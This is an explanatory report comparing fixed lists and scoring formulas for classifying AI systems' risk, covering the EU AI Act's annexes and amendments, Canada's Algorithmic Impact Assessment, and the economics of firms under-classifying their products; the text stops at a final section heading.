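# Fixed lists and scoring formulas for classifying the risk of AI systems

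## How a risk class is decided and why it matters

In risk-based regulation, the duties on a product or activity grow with the harm it could do. To apply such a law, someone must first sort the things it covers into risk classes, which are legal categories that each carry their own duties. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, the developer of a high-risk system must run a risk management process, keep detailed technical records and build in human oversight, while the developer of a system outside the Act's special classes has almost no duties. Regulators sort medical devices and bank loans in a similar way.

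Putting an AI system in the high-risk class therefore raises its developer's costs. In *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), the Brussels think tank CEPS estimated that, under the European Commission's original proposal, a firm without a quality management system (the documented procedures that the law requires of high-risk developers) would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. A firm that already had such a system would pay much less. CEPS assumed that only about 10% of AI systems would be high-risk, and the rest would face hardly any of these costs. Firms therefore have an obvious reason to avoid the high-risk class, as Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*.

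### Lists, scores and what lies between them

Suppose a landlord allows pets but worries about dangerous dogs. The landlord could ban Rottweilers, Dobermans and mastiffs by name. This is an enumerated list. In law, such a list names uses or products, and a system is in the risk class if it matches an entry.

The landlord could also give each dog one point for every full 10 kilograms of weight and five points if it has ever bitten anyone, and refuse any dog with six points or more. This is a scoring formula, a rule that turns several measured or judged factors into a number or grade, which decides the class. Six points is the threshold, the value at which a case moves to the next class. The landlord would accept a 40-kilogram Rottweiler that has never bitten anyone, which scores four, and refuse a 12-kilogram terrier that has, which scores six. The breed list gives the opposite answer for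 both dogs.

Governments use both designs. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a list. According to the FDA's *Device Classification Panels*, the agency has described more than 1,700 types of medical device in federal regulations, and a maker classifies a new product by finding the description that fits it. Canada's federal agencies instead answer a scored questionnaire about their automated decision systems. Many schemes fall between the two.

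One intermediate design is a set of rules that people must apply in a fixed order. The test in the European Commission's online edition of *Article 6* of the AI Act works like this for the sensitive uses that the Act lists in its Annex III, such as hiring:

1. If the system matches an entry in the annex, it starts out as high-risk.
2. It leaves the class if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human assessment.
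3. It returns to the class, whatever the answer at step two, if it profiles people.

The result depends partly on the order of the steps. A firm that stopped after step two would put a profiling tool in the wrong class, even if it had correctly applied every rule it had read.

Another intermediate design is a table with two factors. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators, proposed one in 2014 for software that is itself a medical device, and IMDRF (2025) later built on it. The FDA reproduces the table, in which level IV has the highest impact on patients:

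| Patient's condition | Software informs clinical management | Software drives clinical management | Software treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | I | I | II |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Critical | II | III | IV |

The nine cases in this table follow a scoring formula that weights rows and columns equally. If the rows are worth 1, 2 and 3 points from top to bottom and the columns 1, 2 and 3 points from left to right, the level is the row points plus the column points, minus two. The only exception is the top left cell, where the formula gives zero but the level is I. Writing out every case lets anyone look at an outcome and object to it, but this quickly becomes impractical because ten factors with three values each would need 59,049 cells.

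### Who classifies first, and who checks

In most of these schemes, the regulated firm or agency first classifies its own system, and a regulator may check the classification later. How much this self-classification matters depends on when the check comes and how likely it is.

Under the AI Act, the party that develops a system and places it on the market, called the provider, first decides the system's risk class. The European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems* tells firms to begin with the intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider states in its instructions and documents. A provider who concludes that a system on the list is not high-risk must write down the reasoning and register the system, but does not need permission to sell it. Under *Article 80*, in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the Act, a national market surveillance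 authority that has sufficient reason to doubt the class must evaluate the system. AI in products that already need an outside assessment before sale, such as lifts, follows a separate route into the high-risk class. These rules have not yet had a full trial because EU legislators postponed the high-risk duties in 2026. The European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

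Medical device makers in the United States also look up their own class, but they often deal with the regulator sooner. The FDA's *Classify Your Medical Device* explains that every device in the three classes must satisfy general controls, Class II adds special controls, and Class III adds premarket approval, in which the agency reviews the evidence before the device goes on sale. The class also determines which submission, if any, the maker must file before selling the device. If a submission is required, FDA staff can catch a wrong class before the device reaches patients, but if the class is exempt from filing, a mistake can remain until something draws attention to it.

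Banks must fund part of their lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information*, give the usual reason for this requirement: a safer bank benefits the whole financial system but collects none of that benefit, so it will hold too little capital if left alone. International rules give each loan a risk weight, which works like a risk class. At the basic 8% requirement, a loan of 1 million needs 80,000 of capital at a weight of 100% and 40,000 at a weight of 50%. Supervisors set the weights for some banks and let others, usually large ones, calculate weights from their own estimates of how borrowers will behave. Supervisors must approve these banks' models first and can inspect them later.

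### When a wrong class pays

Under-classification puts a system in a lower class than the rules, correctly applied, would give it, and leaves people without protections the legislature meant them to have. Over-classification puts a system in a higher class than its actual risk warrants, which wastes money and may keep a useful product off the market. Even a perfectly applied rule can over-classify, as the landlord's breed list did with the placid Rottweiler.

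Either error can be an honest mistake or a strategy, and the two look much the same from outside. For example, a small provider of software that ranks job applicants may never have read the annex that lists recruitment. Another provider may have read it closely and then described its product in the manual as a tool for sorting files. Both products end up in the same wrong class, and in the second case the firm itself wrote the documents that an inspector will consult first.

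A company can game a risk assessment without making a false statement, by choosing whichever reading of an ambiguous method gives the best result. Gasiola and colleagues call this "risk hacking". The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and the severity of harm, but the EU has published no method for calculating it. Suppose that a chatbot harms a user in one conversation out of 100,000 and holds 10 million conversations a year. Harm is very rare per conversation, but the provider should expect about a hundred cases a year. Gasiola and colleagues also describe a firm that estimates probability purely from recorded events. The firm has a motive to record little, because a harm that nobody observed gets a probability of zero and therefore a risk of zero.

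The economics of when a firm would bother with any of this goes back to Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, puts the core of it simply. What deters an offender is, to a first approximation, the probability of punishment times its size, so a $1,000 fine with one chance in ten of conviction weighs as much as a certain loss of $100. Write S for the compliance cost that a firm saves by under-classifying, p for the probability of detection and F for the penalty. If the firm values every euro equally, under-classification pays when

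S > p × F, or equivalently when p < S / F.

Suppose, for illustration, that the lower class saves a firm 300,000 and the fine is 5 million. The firm breaks even if its chance of being caught is 300,000 divided by 5 million, or 6%. If it expects regulators to catch a smaller share of offenders than that, it gains on average by cheating. The CEPS estimates suggest that a saving of this size is realistic for a firm that starts from nothing.

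In practice, a firm that regulators catch usually has to comply, so it keeps the saving only if it isn't caught. Under-classification then pays when (1 − p) × S exceeds p × F, which lowers the break-even point slightly, from 6% to about 5.7%. Intent matters far more than this adjustment. Article 80 provides for fines when a provider misclassified a system to circumvent the requirements, or failed to correct the class in the time the authority allowed. A provider whose error looks honest, and who corrects it promptly, can escape the fine under that article. If regulators detect one under-classified system in five and prove intent in a fifth of those cases, the chance of a fine is 4%, which is below the break-even point even though the 20% detection rate is well above it.

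Penalties also vary with the size of the firm. *Article 99* of the Act caps fines for breaches of providers' high-risk duties at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, the lower of the two amounts applies, according to *Chapter XII*, the Future of Life Institute's edition of the penalties chapter. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €300 million. If a firm that is caught also loses what it saved, a breach that saves this company €300,000 would pay only if the chance of detection were below about one in a thousand. For a start-up with a turnover of €5 million, the cap is €150,000, and the same breach would pay unless the chance of detection exceeded two-thirds. A recalled product or a lost customer may cost more than the fine, but the small firm clearly has less to fear from the statute.

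Legislators cannot fix this just by raising every fine. Stigler argued that penalties must rise with the seriousness of the offense, because a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take five thousand. Likewise, a provider that faced the maximum fine for any misclassification would have no financial reason to stop at a slight one. Heavy fines also frighten honest firms into classifying their systems too high. Suppose a firm with a borderline product sees a 10% chance that an authority will treat its honest classification as evasion. Its expected fine in the example is 500,000, so it would save money by spending 300,000 on duties it may not owe.

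### Deciding in advance or afterwards

The other remedy is to raise the probability of detection, and how much work this takes depends on how the law describes the class. An inspector can check a product against a precise list entry in an afternoon, but checking whether it poses a "significant risk of harm" means reconstructing someone else's judgement.

Legal economists treat this as a choice between rules and standards. Lawmakers fix a rule's content before anyone acts, as with a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, whereas an official or judge decides a standard's content afterwards, for example by ruling on whether a driver's speed was reasonable. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) argues that rules typically cost more to create, while standards typically cost more to use, both for people who must work out in advance what the law will demand and for the adjudicator who applies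 it. A rule is therefore worth its drafting cost when many people will need the answer. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a precise rule costs regulators 2 million more to write than a vague standard, and that for each product a firm spends 1,000 to apply the rule or 21,000 on advice about the standard. The rule saves 20,000 per product and pays for itself after 100 products. For a technology with only five products, the standard is cheaper. Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law demands when they can find out what that is at little expense.

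The difference between a list and a score does not closely match the difference between a rule and a standard. *General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how detailed a law is from when someone supplies the detail. A formula that adds up a dog's weight and its recorded bites is as much a rule as a list of breeds, only more detailed. A questionnaire in which an official rates the seriousness of an impact from one to four contains a standard, however exact the arithmetic that follows. An annex with an exception for systems that pose no significant risk combines a list with a standard. When a short list misplaces a case, the list may just be too short, and a longer one could fix this without leaving anything to later judgement.

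Kaplow assumes that regulators can find out what compliance costs, while Kotowski and colleagues assume that only the firms know. In that case, a regulator who sets a rule must guess, but one who announces a vague standard and waits can learn from what firms do in the meantime. Waiting can work well with many small firms, because none of them can sway the outcome alone, but a single large bank can exploit it. If raising capital later would be expensive, the bank starts with little, expecting that the regulator will not impose a change that by then costs more than it is worth. By the same logic, a large AI developer whose product already runs inside thousands of customers' systems would be hard to move into a stricter class.

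On this account, such posturing cannot affect rules, because their content is fixed before the firm acts. But Kotowski and colleagues assume that regulators can verify what every firm does and enforce the rule perfectly, which does not hold under self-classification. The provider cannot influence the wording of the list, but it writes the description that determines whether its product matches an entry. The p in the inequality above is the probability that anyone compares that description with the product.

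## The case for fixed lists of high-risk uses

Whether an inspector can compare a provider's description with a list depends on what its entries describe. Under the AI Act, a system can be high-risk through either of two annexes. Annex I lists product safety laws, and Annex III lists uses of AI, such as filtering job applications.

### Two routes into the high-risk class

Annex I contains no products, only the EU laws that govern them, among them the laws on toys, lifts, gas appliances, medical devices, cars and aircraft. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an AI system becomes high-risk by this route if it meets both of these conditions:

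1. It is itself a product under one of the listed laws, or it is a safety component of such a product.
2. The law requires an outside body to assess the product before it goes on sale.

A component is a safety component if it is meant to prevent or reduce danger, like a camera system that stops a robot when a person comes too close. It also counts if its failure would endanger people or property. AI that times a lift's doors is a safety component even if the maker uses it only for efficiency, because doors that close at the wrong moment can injure someone. AI that recommends music in a connected toy is not a safety component.

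Some product laws let a manufacturer skip assessment by an outside body if it follows published technical standards. Under the draft guidelines, this choice does not change the system's risk class. Otherwise, a toy maker could leave the high-risk class by picking a different procedure.

Annex III works more like the landlord's list of breeds. It has 25 entries in eight areas, and some entries also name a neighbouring use that stays out. These examples come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*:

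| Area | A listed use | A use that the annex excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people remotely | Confirming that a person is who they claim to be |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic or water supply | |
| Education | Evaluating what students have learned | |
| Employment | Filtering job applications | |
| Essential services | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Detecting financial fraud |
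| Law enforcement | Assessing a person's risk of becoming a crime victim | |
| Migration and borders | Identifying people at the border | Verifying travel documents |
| Justice and democracy | Influencing how people vote | Organising a campaign's logistics |

Suppose a company sells software that marks students' essays. On its AI Act help pages, the European Commission says the company should first establish whether the product is an AI system and what its intended purpose is, and then check the annexes. The manual describes a marking tool for universities. No product safety law covers it, but Annex III lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes, whether they mark 30 essays a year or 3 million. The software is therefore high-risk unless it qualifies for the exception for systems that pose no significant risk. Before it reaches that exception, the company does not have to count the students,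 estimate how often the software gets a mark wrong or ask how easily a student can appeal.

Splitting the product into parts does not help the company either. WSGR Data Advisor, a blog by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, points out that the draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one if their outputs feed into the same decision.

### Who weighs the factors

When the Commission changes the list, it has to answer the questions that the company can skip. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* lists eleven factors the Commission must consider. Several concern the system itself: its intended purpose, how widely it is used, what data it processes, and how far it acts without a human able to override it. Others concern the harm, including whether the system has already caused any, how severe and widespread it could become, and how easily it could be reversed. The Commission must also consider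 whether affected people can avoid the outcome and whether they are in a weak position compared with the deployer, the party that uses the system. The remaining factors are the system's benefits and how well existing EU law already prevents or remedies the harm.

A scoring formula could use the same factors, but Article 7 assigns them no points or weights. The Commission may add a use if its risk is at least equal to the risk of the systems already in Annex III. The article does not specify whether to compare the new use with the most dangerous of those systems, the least dangerous or something in between.

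Suppose the Commission wants to add software that landlords use to screen tenants to the list. It would first have to argue that renting a home is an essential private service, because Article 7 only allows new uses within the eight existing areas. It would then consider that tenants have little power over landlords and often cannot refuse the screening, and it might weigh this against the protection they already have under discrimination law. If it added the use, makers of such software would not repeat this analysis and would only check whether they sell software for screening tenants.

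Under the amended rules in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Commission's addition of a use to the list takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the national governments, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period by three months. To remove a use, the Commission must show that the use no longer poses a significant risk and that removing it does not lower the overall level of protection.

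### How the EU came to choose a list of uses

The European Commission's first proposal, its *White Paper On Artificial Intelligence* (2020), used a different test, under which an AI application was high-risk only if a firm used it in a risky sector and in a way that made significant risks likely. In *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, the law blog Inside Privacy reports that future legislation was to list the sectors "specifically and exhaustively", with healthcare, transport and energy as likely candidates. Even with healthcare on the list, a hospital's appointment system would normally not count as high-risk, because a fault in it would not be serious enough.

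The sector half of this test was a list, while the other half was a standard that each firm would have to interpret for itself. Employers in every sector hire people, so no list of sectors could capture recruitment software without capturing nearly everything else. The White Paper therefore made an exception under which some uses, such as recruitment, would be high-risk whatever the sector, according to *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*, a brief from cep, a German think tank separate from CEPS. The Scottish Government's *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence* called the two-part test clear but warned that its simplicity could cause trouble with complex uses.

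The European Commission's *Impact assessment on a Regulatory Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compared options including a voluntary label, separate rules for each sector, binding rules for high-risk AI in all sectors, and binding rules for all AI. The Commission preferred binding rules for high-risk systems, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It reasoned that this would place the burden only where it expected serious harm. This choice made it much more important to define which systems count as high-risk, since a voluntary label or a law for all AI would not have needed that definition.

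The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* replaced the list of sectors with the eight areas in Annex III and the named uses within them. Under the proposal, any system that matched an Annex III entry was automatically high-risk. During the negotiations, Parliament and the Council added the exception for systems without significant risk, which restored part of the White Paper's open standard as a way for listed systems to avoid the high-risk classification.

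### The arguments for a list

The White Paper called for a definition of high-risk AI that would be "clear and easily understandable and applicable for all parties concerned". This argument from legal certainty is strongest for firms that have not built anything yet. A start-up that plans to write essay-marking software can find the entry on learning outcomes before it hires a programmer and include the cost of compliance in its price. A firm that has to estimate the probability of harm may not learn its system's risk class until it has collected data from real users. Kaplow's point that a detailed rule is worth the effort of writing when many people need the answer also applies here, because thousands of firms may ask the same question about recruitment software.

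The AI Act has not yet provided much of this certainty. The law gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to publish guidelines with practical examples, but it published only a draft, on 19 May. According to WSGR Data Advisor, the draft contains more than 130 pages of examples. The guidelines will not bind the courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what an entry on the list means. Still, most of those pages deal with borderline cases, so a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants hardly needs them.

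Supporters of lists also want elected legislators, rather than individual providers, to decide which uses are high-risk. Annex III includes credit scoring but excludes fraud detection, although a bank can use either one to refuse a customer. Reasonable people could disagree with that line, but legislators voted on it in public, so opponents know which words they would have to change and whom they would have to persuade. If each provider weighed the same interests privately, firms could draw the line in many different places without any public vote.

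A list can also rest on facts that outsiders can check. A rejected applicant may find out that an employer used software to filter applications, and that alone is enough to match the software to Annex III. The applicant doesn't need to know the software's error rate, which the firm may never have measured. Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, defended simple rules for banks partly because complicated ones are opaque to outsiders.

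The weakness of this argument is that the provider writes the documents that state its product's intended purpose. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission addresses this by reading all of those documents together, so a clause in the terms of service that rules out high-risk uses is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. A firm that wants to keep its recruitment tool out of the high-risk class by relabelling it therefore has to stop advertising it to recruiters, which may cost more than the paperwork for a high-risk system. A competitor or journalist can check the advertisements without access to the software.

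The remaining argument for fixed lists is that benefits should not offset some kinds of harm. A formula that adds up factors lets a good result on one make up for a bad result on another. Suppose an AI system helps an asylum office decide 10,000 cases faster but leads it to wrongly reject 20 people. The time saved could outweigh the 20 errors in a formula, but many people would say that no amount of time saved can justify sending someone back to persecution. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin similarly described rights as trumps, which take priority over gains to society as a whole.

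Article 7 reflects this view only in part. It requires the Commission to treat any outcome that harms health, safety or fundamental rights as not easily reversible, so nobody may score such harm as minor on the grounds that a court could correct it later. But the Commission must also consider the system's benefits, including benefits to society at large. The Act therefore lets the Commission weigh some harms against benefits when it changes the list, but does not let the provider do so, since the provider has the most to gain from a favourable result. This position is weaker than Dworkin's but easier to defend, because even a legislature that refuses to weigh rights against benefits has to decide which uses are worth regulating.

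### Lists in South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, stays closer to the White Paper. It lists areas such as energy, drinking water, medical devices, hiring and loan screening, but an AI system in one of them is "high-impact" only if it may significantly affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The operator must make that judgement and can ask the science ministry to confirm it. This gives firms an official answer, but the ministry has to examine cases one by one, which a pure list would avoid. The government can add new areas by presidential decree, while the Commission is confined to the existing ones.

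Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, passed in 2024, listed decisions instead of purposes. A system was high-risk if, once in use, it made a "consequential decision" or was a substantial factor in making one. These decisions covered education, employment, lending, government services, healthcare, housing, insurance and legal services. This wording made the provider's instructions less important. If a landlord used a general data tool to reject tenants, the rejection mattered regardless of what the tool's maker intended. The drawback is that a developer may not know what decisions its customers make with the tool. Colorado's legislators, like those in the EU, reconsidered the timing, and in 2025 they moved the start of the duties from 1 February to 30 June 2026.

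### Gaps, edges and old entries

The most obvious objection to any list is that it misses things. WSGR Data Advisor points out that a system that predicts whether a particular person will become the victim of a crime is high-risk, while one that predicts whether crime will happen in a certain place is not. The second system never names anyone, but it will affect the residents of a district if police use it to send more patrols there. Defenders of lists can reply that this gap is easy to see and that the Commission could close it, since law enforcement is one of the eight areas.

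That reply does not work for uses outside the eight areas. A chatbot sold as a companion to lonely teenagers fits none of them, even if it turns out to be more harmful than most of the systems on the list. The Commission cannot add it under Article 7, so Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act. The eight areas date from the 2021 proposal, which came out nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

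Legislators can amend the Act when they are determined to. In response to the spread of "nudification" apps, the European Union's 2026 regulation bans AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A companion ban covers child sexual abuse material, and both have applied since 2 December 2026. The bans also reach systems that are not intended to produce such images. A provider is in breach if the images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and it has not taken adequate measures to prevent them, even if the manual describes a harmless photo editor. An entry on a list can therefore depend on what a system does. But hardly anyone would defend this harm in public, so the episode is weak evidence of how quickly legislators would act on a use with many respectable customers.

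For less urgent cases, the Commission has to review Annex III every year, and Article 7 is supposed to keep the list up to date. However, Article 7 is in the part of the Act that legislators postponed, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu it takes effect on 2 December 2027. The delay gave firms more time to prepare, but it also held back the quickest way of updating the list. By that date, the entries will be about three and a half years old, and nobody will have enforced them.

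Critics also object that fixed lists put similar products in different classes. Software that grades university students is high-risk, while a language app that gives similar feedback is not if its course doesn't lead to a recognised qualification. That difference matters to the learner, because a bad mark from the app doesn't keep anyone from getting a degree. Scoring formulas also separate similar cases. Under the landlord's formula, a dog with five points may stay and a dog with six may not, only because of where the threshold was set.

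A stronger objection to lists is that they ignore scale. A firm with eight employees that filters 40 job applications a year matches the same entry as a multinational that filters 4 million. Under Article 7, scale is a factor in deciding whether a use goes on the list, but it does not affect whether a particular product matches an entry. The reply is that each applicant to the small firm has as much to lose as an applicant to the large one. This is a convincing argument about rights, but a less convincing one about where a regulator should spend a limited budget.

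### Shrinking a list without changing its entries

Legislators can update a list without adding or deleting entries. The 2026 regulation left all 25 entries in Annex III unchanged but redefined "safety component", a term on which the Annex I route depends. Legislators argued that the old definition was so unclear that it could put products in the high-risk class without good reason.

Under the amended definition, a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Article 6, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's edition, now also excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of things like user assistance, convenience or quality control. But such a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, so AI that times a lift's doors remains in the class.

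So far, the effect looks small, since the Commission's draft guidelines had already reached much the same result in May. But another new paragraph goes further by excluding outside assessments that a product needs only because of risks unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. Suppose a smart door lock needs an outside assessment only because of its radio transmitter, but its AI could fail and trap a family in a fire. The AI is a safety component, and on a literal reading of the 2024 text the lock met both conditions. Under the new text, it fails the second condition and is no longer high-risk, although the danger to the family is the same.

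The new wording also leaves unclear whether a risk to property alone makes a feature high-risk. The definition of a safety component mentions danger to "persons or property", but the clause that brings convenience features back into the high-risk class mentions only "health and safety". A manufacturer might argue that an AI feature that could flood an empty flat but could not hurt anyone is no longer high-risk, and a court would have to decide.

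These changes matter for gaming because the two tests for a safety component rely on different evidence. An authority judges a system's purpose from manuals and sales material, while the failure test depends on how the system is built and how it can break down. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission rates the provider's control over the purpose test as high and its control over the failure test as lower. The failure test is therefore harder to influence through careful wording, but an inspector needs technical documents and expertise to apply it.

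Legislators also moved the law on machinery from one section of Annex I to another. AI safety components in machinery can still be classified as high-risk, but most of the AI Act's duties no longer apply to them directly. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Whether the change lowers protection depends on how well the Commission writes them.

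The new starting dates may shrink the list's practical reach more than any of these definitions. The European Parliament attributes the delay partly to missing technical standards. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management. Until the high-risk duties begin, firms can keep putting listed systems on the market without meeting them, and many of those systems will stay exempt. Under the amended Act, a system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design changes significantly afterwards, and a single lawful sale before then also exempts later copies of the same model.

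A firm that sells the first copy of its recruitment software on 1 December 2027 could therefore keep selling the same design for years without high-risk duties, while a competitor that starts one day later would have to meet all of them. Most AI products change often, so many will lose this exemption quickly, but firms have an incentive to call each update minor. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

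## The case for scoring several factors

Under Annex III, a firm that filters 40 job applications a year has the same duties as one that filters 4 million. Supporters of scoring want the duties to depend on factors such as the data a system uses, the people it affects and how easily someone can undo its mistakes. Canada's federal government has used this approach since April 2019, and it publishes its rules in enough detail for an outsider to recompute a result.

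### How the Canadian questionnaire works

A Canadian department that wants to automate decisions about members of the public, or parts of those decisions, must fill in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. It does so at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. In the current rules, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, 65 questions measure risk and 41 measure mitigation, meaning the steps the department takes to control that risk. The points break down as follows:

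| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk areas** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation areas** | **41** | **77** |

In the impact area, officials judge how badly a decision could affect people's rights, health and income, and whether anyone could reverse it. The data area covers matters such as personal information and security classification, and it can contribute slightly more points than the impact area.

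The calculation has three steps:

1. Add up the risk points. The total is the raw impact score.
2. Add up the mitigation points. If they reach 80% of the maximum, take 15% off the raw score. If they don't, leave it alone.
3. Express the result as a percentage of 169. Up to 25% is Level I (little to no impact), up to 50% is Level II (moderate), up to 75% is Level III (high) and anything above that is Level IV (very high).

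The level determines what the department must do under the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. At Level II, a system may issue decisions without direct human involvement, but at Level III and above a human must make the final decision.

A system with a raw score of 95 is at 56% of the maximum, which puts it in Level III. Eighty percent of the 77 mitigation points is 61.6, so the department needs 62 to lower the score. With 62, the score falls by 14.25 points to 80.75, or 48%, and the system moves to Level II, where a human decision-maker is no longer required. With 61 or fewer, the score stays at 95 and the system stays in Level III.

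### Where the deduction changes the level

Finding every score at which this happens requires knowing how the tool rounds, which the published bands don't make clear. Level I runs from 0% to 25% and Level II from 26% to 50%, but 43 points out of 169 is 25.4%. A comment on GitHub, which hosts the tool's code, dates from when the maximum was 126 and puts Level I at 0 to 31 points and Level II at 32 to 63. Since 32 points was also 25.4% of the maximum, the line seems to lie at exactly 25%, with no rounding of percentages. On today's scale, Level I would then end at 42 points, Level II at 84 and Level III at 126.

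The tool does appear to round the score itself. In an assessment by Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department that buys for the government, a raw score of 54 became 46 after the deduction, although 85% of 54 is 45.9. On these assumptions, the deduction lowers the level for the following raw scores:

| Raw score | Level without the deduction | Level with it |
|---|---|---|
| 43 to 49 | II | I |
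| 85 to 99 | III | II |
| 127 to 148 | IV | III |

The level of a system with a raw score of 149 depends on when the tool rounds. The deduction lowers the score to 126.65, just under the Level IV threshold of 126.75, but rounding before the comparison would give 127 and leave the system at Level IV.

The deduction matters for 44 of the 170 possible raw scores. The range of affected scores is widest at the top, because a 15% deduction takes more points off a high score than a low one. Systems with the most serious potential impact therefore have the most room to move down.

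Safeguards deserve some credit, because a department that tests its data for bias and lets people appeal has made its system safer, and a score that left this out would discourage the effort. But the tool doesn't match safeguards to risks. A department can miss 15 of the 77 points and still get the full deduction, and the points it misses may be for the problem that made its raw score high.

### When nobody knows the answer

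The Secretariat instructs officials who don't know the answer to a question to choose the option that scores lowest. This is cautious for the mitigation questions, where a department gets no credit for a safeguard it isn't sure exists, but not for the risk questions, where an unknown danger gets the lowest available score.

Suppose a department buys software from a vendor and does not know whether it draws on several data sources or connects to other IT systems. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists each answer given in an older version of the tool, where a yes to either question added four points. If the system's true raw score is 88, it belongs in Level III, but if the department answers "unknown" to both questions, it scores 80 and is placed in Level II. Asking the vendor could therefore move the system to the stricter level. The firm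 that records little harm in Gasiola and colleagues' example has the same motive to avoid a stricter level, but the department is following official instructions.

The questionnaire could instead assign the highest score to any question a department can't yet answer. That would give departments a strong reason to find the answers, but it would overstate risk early in a project, when many answers aren't yet known. Because departments complete the questionnaire twice, the government could let them assume the lowest score at the design stage and require the highest one before the system goes into use.

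Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025), officials can answer "Unsure" when asked whether the training data represent the people the system serves and whether the data contain biases that could lead to discrimination, but they must explain why they are unsure. Unlike a blank, an "Unsure" answer can be given points in the score.

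Outside experts also check some of the answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to first compare the responses with the available evidence and, if they find discrepancies, to pause until the department has dealt with them. Level I systems need no reviewer, Levels II and III need at least one, and Level IV needs two. A wrong or missing answer that lowers a system from Level II to Level I therefore also removes the requirement for a review that could catch the error.

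### What a score can do that a list cannot

The main argument for scoring is proportionality. Under Annex III a system is either high-risk or not, whereas a four-level scale can impose light requirements on mildly risky systems and heavy ones on very risky systems. A scale can also reduce the incentive to cheat. In the earlier example, a firm that saved 300,000 by under-classifying its system and faced a fine of 5 million broke even at a 6% chance of detection. If the law spread the same 300,000 evenly over three steps, moving down one level would save only 100,000, and the break-even point would fall to 2%. Regulators would then need to catch far fewer offenders to make cheating unprofitable. However, with three boundaries instead of one, more systems lie close to a boundary, and a firm that drops two or three levels at once still saves most of the money.

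A scoring formula also covers uses that nobody thought to list. The Canadian directive applies to any system, tool or statistical model that helps a department make an administrative decision about a client. It therefore assigns a level to software that helps decide who gets a commercial fishing licence, a use that Annex III does not list.

But this breadth comes from the directive's scope, not its scoring formula. The companion chatbot for lonely teenagers, which Annex III misses, is also outside the Canadian scheme because no department uses it to make decisions. A formula that covered the whole market would have to apply to every provider, including those that make spam filters and chess programs. If the questionnaire took 20 hours, 1,000 providers would spend 20,000 hours on it. If only 10% of them ended up with real duties, as CEPS assumed for the AI Act, the other 900 would spend 18,000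 hours learning that they had none. With a list, most of them could find that out in minutes.

A scoring tool can also be open to public scrutiny. The Government of Canada publishes the tool's code under an open licence, and each answer's label in the code includes its weight, so a "Yes" labelled "item1-3" is worth three points. A critic who thinks the tool undervalues harm to health can point to the number and propose another. A firm's private judgement that its system poses no significant risk would be much harder to challenge.

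Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, reports that the Secretariat sets the points for a question by judging its significance relative to the other questions. The points therefore reflect what officials consider important. That is a respectable basis for a policy, but it does not measure how often systems with a given score harm people. Kaye also warns that scores based on self-assessment can add risks of their own when people misread them.

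The openness has also exposed an odd effect of changing the questionnaire. An earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 risk questions worth up to 126 points, and questions about the system itself earned no points. Level II began at 32 points then and begins at about 43 now. Each new question raises the maximum score and therefore the threshold, so an unchanged system that scores few points on the new questions can drop a level. This may be why Employment and Social Development Canada got Level II for a benefits-sorting system with 27 points and, on a later version of the tool, Level I for a very similar system with 30.

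Supporters of scoring often say that a formula, unlike a list, can take scale into account, but it can do so only if it includes a question that measures it. The 2025 text has a question about what proportion of a programme's clients the system will cover, but no scored question about how many clients there are. The answer would therefore be higher for a system that handles all 40 applicants to a tiny programme than for one that handles a third of 3 million.

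### Other proposals to grade by several factors

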